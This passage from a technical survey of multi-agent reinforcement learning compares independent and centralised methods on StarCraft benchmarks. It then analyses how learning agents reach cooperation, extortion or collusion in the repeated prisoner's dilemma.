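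The length of training also affects the comparison. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a value-based method, reports that MAPPO learned very slowly on three SMAC maps where Yu and colleagues' MAPPO eventually won 88 to 100 percent of battles. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) puts QMIX ahead of MAPPO, 26.0 to 17.7 percent, in a five-unit SMACv2 battle, but after only about 3 million steps and with three seeds. The paper cautions against reading its results as a final ranking.

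### Where the methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Zhao and Xie's comparison controls for more than most such comparisons do. They put every method into one codebase, changed little except how each one computes the advantage, and used five seeds and 10 million steps. PPO-Mix in the table trains PPO actors with a QMIX-style mixing network, so it represents value decomposition but is not QMIX.

| SMACv2 battle | MAPPO | IPPO | PPO-Mix |
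|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 56.5 | 54.2 | 61.1 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 50.5 | 57.7 | 57.0 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 42.3 | 37.5 | 41.5 |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 53.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 40.0 | 34.7 | 37.6 |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 39.8 | 21.8 | 32.0 |

No method leads consistently with five units per side. With ten, MAPPO beats IPPO by 5 to 18 points, whereas Ellis and colleagues reported near-identical results. On five older SMAC maps, IPPO matched or beat MAPPO, while PPO-Mix won only about a quarter of the battles on three of them. A central critic may therefore help more with larger teams and more varied battles, as it did in five-player Hanabi, but the evidence comes from a handful of maps.

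Results in newer battle simulators are similarly mixed. *TABX* (2026) finds that IPPO and MAPPO are strong in most of its scenarios, with IPPO ahead in three of them, and that QMIX does better than independent Q-learning.

In MARL-BattleGrounds, two teams of five characters with different abilities, such as a healer and a tank, fight each other on maps they did not train on. Hawili and colleagues tuned six learning methods and trained each for about 250 million steps. IPPO with a recurrent network came first, ahead of versions of MAPPO, QMIX and VDN, and would win about 80 percent of decisive games against an average entrant. It was also the only method still clearly improving at the end of training. The comparison with QMIX is slightly uneven because the IPPO agents received individual rewards for actions such as kills and healing, while QMIX received the sum of those rewards.

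Independent PPO is competitive with MAPPO and QMIX in team battles, and current results do not support a general ranking of the three. QMIX tends to learn from fewer steps, but the PPO methods often match or overtake it with more training.

### How independent the agents are

In most of these experiments, the "independent" agents share network weights. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave all agents the same actor and critic weights, and Yu and colleagues did so when the agents were of the same kind. Agents that share weights learn from each other's experience, and their policies change together. Tan's hunters had a harder problem because they kept separate tables.

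Yu and colleagues measured the effect of parameter sharing by training MAPPO with a separate network for each agent. The win rate fell from 88.3 to 11.4 percent on the hydralisk map, from 90.6 to 13.0 on *MMM2* and from 89.1 to 44.4 with five marines against six. On easy maps it barely changed. The separate networks may have done worse because teammates changed in different ways or because each network had less data. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it tested MAPPO, not IPPO.

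Sharing parameters can also hurt performance. In an example by Kuba and colleagues, an even number of agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns a reward of 1 only if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other. If all agents must follow the same policy, the best they can do is choose each number with probability 1/2, which succeeds with probability 2/2ⁿ, or about 0.2 percent for ten agents. Giving the shared network each agent's identity as an input removes this limit in principle, because the network can then give different agents different policies.

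In practice, dissimilar agents may still be hard for one network to control. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) reports that PPO with shared weights did poorly in a task with several types of agent, while separate IPPO learners did well, even with teammates they had not trained with. The paper suggests that constantly changing partners kept each agent from relying on private conventions. By contrast, the members of Hawili and colleagues' winning team shared one network, and replacing one of them with an agent trained by another method nearly always lowered the team's score.

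SMAC also suits independent learning because the enemy's script never changes, so all the non-stationarity comes from teammates, who share the same goal. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) compared untuned methods on four other games. Independent learners did about as well as multi-agent methods in cooperative and competitive games when they could see the full state. In a predator-prey game that mixes cooperation and competition, they learned to do well individually but not to cooperate with their allies.

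The StarCraft battles also rarely penalize an agent for attempting its part of a good joint action. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SMACv2's payoffs as nearly monotonic, because SMACv2 kept SMAC's reward design. The paper finds little difference on SMACv2 between QMIX and a method that can represent more payoffs. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that a battle lets agents coordinate step by step instead of all at once.

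Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues offer some support for this idea in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026). They trained IPPO and MAPPO agents without shared weights on 12 StarCraft-style maps, with ten seeds and separate tuning for each map. On the three maps modelled on SMACv2, they found no sign that agents coordinated their actions within a single step beyond what their observations explained. On two of the three, one agent's past behaviour helped predict another's next action. However, they measured only what the trained agents did, and a different solution might need closer timing.

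Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested IPPO on a stag hunt, a game that penalises an agent for attacking the prey without its partner. IPPO suffered from relative overgeneralisation there, as many value-decomposition methods do.

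## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and policies with memory

Players on a StarCraft team share one reward, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma each player has its own. If each does the best it can for itself, both may end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In every round, the players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

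### What counts as the state

The rules of the repeated prisoner's dilemma are the same every round, so the game has a single state, and a stationary policy is one fixed probability of cooperating. Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates and 1 more if the other player defects. A player's move has no effect on a stationary opponent's later moves, so the best response is to defect every round. Mutual defection, which earns each player 1 per round, is therefore the only stationary equilibrium. Letting policies depend on the round number doesn't make cooperation an equilibrium, because they still cannot react to a defection.

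If the state records the last joint action, the game has five states, one for the start and one for each of the four joint actions. Grim trigger is the policy that cooperates at the start and after mutual cooperation, and defects otherwise. It depends only on the current state, so it is stationary in the enlarged game. If both players follow it, each earns 3 per round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 per round afterwards, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, that is, if the discount factor γ is at least 1/2. With γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. After a defection, the other player will always defect, so defecting is the best reply there too.

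The table compares four policies that depend only on the previous round. The last column gives the conditions under which two players who both follow the policy are in equilibrium from every state.

| Policy | After mutual cooperation | After one player defected | After mutual defection | Equilibrium from every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | For any γ |
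| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | If γ ≥ 1/2 |
| Pavlov | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Copy the other's last move | Defect | Never |

Tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect. After mutual defection, two tit-for-tat players defect forever, but if γ is above 1/4, either would do better by cooperating once and then returning to tit-for-tat, which earns 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on. Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating are still in a Nash equilibrium if γ is at least 2/3.

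Pavlov punishes a defection for only one round. The defector gains 2 and loses 2 a round later, so defecting is worthwhile with any discounting. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) gives the general condition for Pavlov to be an equilibrium, that γ must exceed the gain from defecting divided by the loss from one round of mutual defection. Here that ratio is 2/2 = 1. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 4 instead of 3, the ratio would be 1/3, and Pavlov could be an equilibrium for γ above 1/3.

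Whether stationary policies can sustain cooperation therefore depends on what the designer puts into the state. Wang and Wu (2026) prove a general version of this in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*. If the last L public signals of a repeated game are treated as its state, the equilibria in strategies that react only to those signals are exactly the stationary equilibria of the enlarged game.

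### The price of memory

The state set grows quickly with memory length. In the prisoner's dilemma, remembering up to two rounds requires 21 states, five rounds 1,365, and ten rounds about 1.4 million. A player has 32 deterministic policies with one round of memory and about 2.1 million with two. Adding players makes this worse because each remembered round then has many more possible joint actions.

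Memory also creates many more equilibria, and some are unfair. Suppose player A alternates between defecting and cooperating while player B always cooperates, and both defect forever if either departs from this pattern. Two rounds of memory are enough to detect a departure. Player A averages 4 per round and player B only 1.5, but with γ at 0.85 player B cannot gain by departing, because the permanent defection that follows yields only 1 per round. Results known as folk theorems show that repeated games typically have infinitely many equilibria, so learners that reach an equilibrium may still end up in a poor one.

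Sometimes a short summary of the past is enough. In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a two-step game in which both agents see the state. At the first step, A can give up 0.1 of its own reward to give B a reward of 1. At the second, B can give A a reward of 9 without losing any itself. If B rewards A only when A has helped, A helps, and the expected returns are 8.9 for A and 6 for B. In the deterministic equilibria where agents react only to the current state, A never helps and B always gets 5. Lu and colleagues propose adding a balance of virtual money to the state, so that agents can track past favours without storing the whole history. Their example is a weak test of reciprocity, because B loses nothing by rewarding A. If rewarding A reduced B's own return even slightly, B would refuse at the last step, and A would have no reason to help.

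### What ordinary independent learners do

Researchers have trained independent learners on this game since the 1990s. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996), Sandholm and Crites used past joint actions as the state for Q-learning agents. Cooperation emerged in only some of the early studies.

Q-learners can cooperate even without memory. In the simulations of *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), memoryless Q-learners settled on defection only when the gains from cooperation were small. When the gains were large, they cooperated imperfectly, in cycles. Stale Q-values can produce such cycles. Suppose both players value cooperating at 2 and defecting at 2.5, ignore future rewards, and have a learning rate of 0.1. They both defect and get 1, so after four rounds the value of defecting has fallen to 1.98, and both switch to cooperating.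 Occasional exploratory defections then earn 5 and raise the value of defecting until one player switches back to defecting.

This kind of cooperation is a learning error. Each player would earn more by defecting in every round, and neither faces a threat of punishment for doing so. A no-regret algorithm in the same one-state game would almost stop cooperating, because every cooperative move earns at least 1 less than defecting would have in that round.

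When the state includes the last joint action, learners could in principle find grim trigger, but policy-gradient learners usually don't. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave each agent five probabilities of cooperating, one per state. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator −3. With γ at 0.96, cooperation was easy to sustain in equilibrium. Yet over 50 runs, independent learners that followed the exact gradient of their own return averaged −1.98 per round, close to constant defection. Their policy class allowed cooperation, so the failure came from the learning rule.

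Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learning with the same one-round memory can find cooperation, under specific conditions. One Q-table plays both sides, and its initial values are optimistic. Without exploration, learning passes through three stages:

1. Both sides defect, and the value of defecting after mutual defection falls until cooperating there looks better.
2. Both sides now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls too.
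3. When it drops below the value of cooperating, both sides cooperate in both states. This is Pavlov, and the learner stays with it.

Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to small amounts of exploration and observe the same behaviour in deep Q-learning. However, the result depends largely on both players sharing one table. They switch actions at the same time, so without exploration neither ever receives the reward for defecting alone. The result also requires payoffs for which Pavlov is an equilibrium, which excludes 5, 3, 1 and 0.

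### LOLA's look-ahead step

An independent learner asks how its own return would change if the other agent's policy stayed the same. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, asks how its return would change after the other agent's next update. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two policies' parameters and V₁ and V₂ the returns. LOLA assumes that agent 2 will take an ordinary gradient step of size η, and changes θ₁ in proportion to

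∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second term, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how changing agent 1's policy would alter agent 2's learning step, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from that alteration.

A simplified version of the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows the effect. Player 2 cooperates with probability y in every round. Player 1 cooperates with probability x after player 2 has cooperated, and never after a defection. The long-run average payoffs per round are

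V₁ = 1 + 4y − xy − xy² and V₂ = 1 + 4xy − y − xy²

Suppose x is 0.2 and y is 0.5. Player 1's ordinary gradient is −0.75 and player 2's is −0.4, so if both learn independently, player 1 reciprocates less, player 2 cooperates less, and the pair drifts towards mutual defection. LOLA adds a second term to player 1's gradient. Raising x by a small amount raises player 2's gradient by 3 times that amount, and player 1 gains 3.6 for each unit by which y rises, so this term is 3 × 3.6 × η = 10.8η. If η is above about 0.07, the term outweighs −0.75 and player 1 reciprocates more. Once x passes 1/3, player 2 gains by cooperating more.

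In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, and 81 percent of their play matched tit-for-tat. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the figures were −1.17 and 66 percent. About 20 percent of independent learners' play also matched tit-for-tat, but their average of −1.98 means that a fifth of the pairs cannot have cooperated. The next table shows results from a separate test with different pairings. Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent uses ordinary LOLA.

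| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's average reward | Agent 2's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Independent | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Each agent does better with LOLA than with independent learning, whether the other agent uses LOLA or independent learning. An agent gains nothing by using second-order LOLA against an ordinary LOLA agent.

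LOLA also worked in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners took every coin they could, while about 80 percent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. This version of LOLA requires access to the other agent's parameters. When the agents had to estimate these from observed play, the share fell to about 60 percent.

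### When both agents look ahead

LOLA assumes that the other agent is an independent learner. This assumption is false when both agents use LOLA, because each agent accounts for its influence on the other's learning but ignores that the other is doing the same.

The obvious fix is for each agent to assume that the other uses LOLA, then second-order LOLA, and so on. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call two update rules consistent if each agent's step is the correct look-ahead step given the step that the other actually takes. They prove that if the sequence of LOLA orders converges smoothly, its limit is a consistent pair of rules. It doesn't always converge. In one simple game with a look-ahead rate of 1, the error in the agents' expectations of each other rose from 128 for LOLA to 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA. With a rate of 0.1, it fell from 0.08 to 0.000002.

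Willi and colleagues' method, COLA, trains two neural networks to satisfy the consistency equations directly. It is stable over a wider range of look-ahead rates than LOLA. In the prisoner's dilemma, it reaches a near-optimal total payoff without learning tit-for-tat.

LOLA agents can move away from stable points where ordinary learning would settle. Researchers had blamed this defect on LOLA's inconsistency, but Willi and colleagues prove that consistent rules can do the same. *LOQA* (2024) describes stable opponent shaping, which addresses the defect by mixing LOLA with a more stable update that has convergence guarantees. This method still keeps LOLA's mistaken assumption.

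### Learning to shape a learner

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) treats the other agent's learning as part of the environment, which avoids differentiating through that agent's update. A naive co-player plays a batch of games, updates its policy and plays the next batch. The learning-aware agent remembers all the games in this sequence and updates its own policy only when the sequence ends. If the co-player's learning rule is fixed, the environment is stationary over this longer time scale, and the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the co-player's current parameters are the hidden state.

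The method, COALA-PG, differs from an ordinary policy gradient in how it credits an action. Suppose the co-player learns from batches of 100 games. A single defection then has only a hundredth of the influence on the co-player's next update that it would have in a batch of one, but that update affects all 100 games of the next batch. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with the average return of all the parallel games in later batches, plus a hundredth of what the agent earns in the rest of the current game. Earlier methods gave the current game too much weight, and when Meulemans and colleagues trained agents with them in the same way, all the agents ended up defecting.

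Learning-aware agents discover extortion strategies when they play against naive learners. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one of them cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being cheated, 7/26 after cheating and 0 after mutual defection. An opponent who always cooperates gets 1.91 per round, and the extorter gets 3.73. The extorter's gain over mutual defection is three times the opponent's, but the opponent still does better than by defecting. A naive learner that follows its own reward therefore learns to cooperate, even though the split is unfair.

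Two players who try to extort each other can learn to cooperate. If both use the strategy above, they get stuck in mutual defection, since neither cooperates after both defect, and each can gain by giving way. In simulations by Meulemans and colleagues, agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they trained against each other. Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. No agent in those groups updates its policy during the sequence of games, so none can observe that its behaviour changes what others learn.

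The same analysis explains LOLA's success. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the other agent's real parameters. With few simulated steps, this learner still resembles the real opponent, so the agent learns both to shape a learner and to deal with another extorter. With many steps it no longer does, and Meulemans and colleagues found that both agents then try to extort each other and earn little.

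COALA-PG also worked in a simplified two-player version of the game Clean Up. Players earn rewards by picking apples, but apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river, and players can temporarily freeze each other. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with earlier methods and froze each other less often. They still exploited naive partners by leaving them most of the cleaning, but those partners earned more than they did with agents trained with the other methods.

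### Adapting within an episode

COALA-PG requires some agents to be fast naive learners and others to be slow learning-aware ones. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that one agent can fill both roles. A neural network that reads the whole history of an episode can adapt its behaviour during the episode while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning.

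In one experiment, agents with memory trained on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Their partner was another learning agent in half of the episodes and a fixed policy in the other half. Each fixed policy had random cooperation probabilities for five states: the start of the game and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to infer which kind of partner they faced from its moves. Agents trained with advantage actor-critic, an ordinary independent method, learned to cooperate with each other. So did agents trained with a new method that predicts how an episode will continue and favours actions with good predicted outcomes.

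Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in stages, with ten random seeds:

- An agent trained only against the fixed random policies learned to identify its opponent and switch to a best response within the episode.
- They then froze this agent and trained another against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to its partner's behaviour is open to manipulation.
- Two of these extorters, trained against each other, became cooperative.

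Two further experiments support the explanation. Agents that knew from the start of each episode whom they were facing ended in mutual defection, and so did agents that trained only against each other. Neither group needed to adapt during an episode, so partners had no adaptation to exploit.

The evidence comes from one small game, and its fixed length complicates the result. When both players know that the game has 100 rounds, defecting in the last round is always best, so the threat of punishment in round 100 can't deter defection in round 99. The same reasoning applies back to the first round, so cooperation is not an equilibrium of the game the agents played. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but stronger learners might discover how to exploit the ending.

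### The charge that learning looks backwards

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) make a more general criticism in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Model-free reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning and policy gradients, changes a policy so that it would have done better on past data. This makes sense if the future resembles the past, which it doesn't when other agents are learning, so the method "relies on an invalid stationarity assumption". The paper argues that agents should instead learn from predictions of how others will change. Learning-aware methods are a step in this direction, but many assume that the other agents are not learning-aware, because otherwise each agent would have to predict an agent that is predicting it, without end.

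Their solution is an agent that uses one probabilistic model to predict both its own actions and the rest of the world. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a single prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects a payoff of 3 if it cooperates, because its copy will almost certainly cooperate too, and a payoff of 1 if it defects. It therefore cooperates, although defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents reach a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. This requires the true world to be among the possibilities that the agent considers.

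The diagnosis fits the independent learners in Foerster and colleagues' experiments well, but it doesn't apply to all model-free learning. V-learning is model-free, and its guarantee holds however the other agents' policies change. The convergence proofs for independent learners in zero-sum and potential games don't assume stationary opponents either, because the algorithms slow down one part of the learning instead. These methods don't solve the prisoner's dilemma, though, because an algorithm can handle non-stationarity and still learn to defect. The proposed remedy is also far from practical use, since it is a theory of ideal agents, some of which consider every computable world. Decision theorists also disagree about whether one's own choice should count as evidence about someone else's.

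### Which equilibria learning selects

Cooperation is good for both prisoners, but when two sellers cooperate to keep prices high, they are colluding, and their customers pay more. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where several competitors used them.

Wang and Wu ask which of the many equilibria a learning rule reaches in the long run. In their rule, players keep their policies fixed for a long period, or epoch. Each player has a belief about the others' stationary policies and plays a slightly randomised best response to it. After each epoch, players update as follows:

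1. With some fixed probability, a player tests whether its belief fits what it observed.
2. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random.
3. If the belief passes, the player may still draw a new one, with a probability that gets smaller as its own expected payoff gets larger.

The third step determines the outcome. If a player explores with probability 0.01ᵛ, where v is its average payoff per round, it explores once in a million tests after mutual cooperation, worth 3, and once in a hundred after mutual defection, worth 1. Players therefore leave low-payoff equilibria much sooner than high-payoff ones, and the player with the lowest payoff is the most likely to explore. Wang and Wu prove that, as exploration and testing errors become vanishingly rare, the players spend almost all their time in approximate stationary equilibria that maximize the lowest payoff among the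 players.

They then let the state hold the last L public signals. A longer memory never lowers the minimum payoff that learning selects, because players can always ignore the oldest signal. In a model of firms that choose how much to produce, every long-run outcome is collusive if the firms are patient, remember enough rounds and observe each other accurately, and the learning parameters are suitable. Even the least profitable firm then earns more than the competitive level. If the firms are identical, profits can come close to what a monopoly would earn.

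The proof uses a temporary punishment that must lower a defector's payoff by more than it gained from defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 and one round of punishment takes away at most 2, so Pavlov fails to deter defection. Two rounds take away 2γ + 2γ², which is enough if the discount factor γ is at least 0.62.

Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" under these conditions, but their claim applies to a rule that makes satisfied players explore less, not to pricing software in general. Their players also know the game's payoffs, start and end their epochs together, and can restart the game to collect data. Wang and Wu note that the state set grows with memory, which limits the size of the games the method can handle.

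### The case for keeping stationary policies

Stationary policies remain attractive in repeated games because they are compact and easier to analyse. A policy that remembers one round takes five numbers per player, and when the other players' policies are fixed, each player faces an MDP. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that no player can gain by deviating from an equilibrium in such policies, even to a policy with more memory. This guarantee covers only one player deviating at a time. In the one-state prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is such an equilibrium, although both players would do better if they switched to cooperation together.

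Lin and colleagues want policies that react to more than the state. They write policies as program code, which a language model reads and revises in response to the other player's code. In theory, two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, for instance if each cooperates only when the other is equivalent to itself. Lin and colleagues tested the approach on small coordination games and on a grid game in which agents gather food together.

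Criticisms of stationary policies and of learning rules that assume a stationary world call for different remedies. If the state contains no record of past play, no learning rule can produce a stationary equilibrium with cooperation, so the remedy is to add memory. If the state already contains that record, the obstacle is how the agents learn. LOLA changes the update rule, while Weis and colleagues' actor-critic agents keep an ordinary update rule and train with more varied partners. After training, each LOLA policy in the prisoner's dilemma is again a set of five fixed probabilities, so it is a stationary policy of the game with one round of memory.
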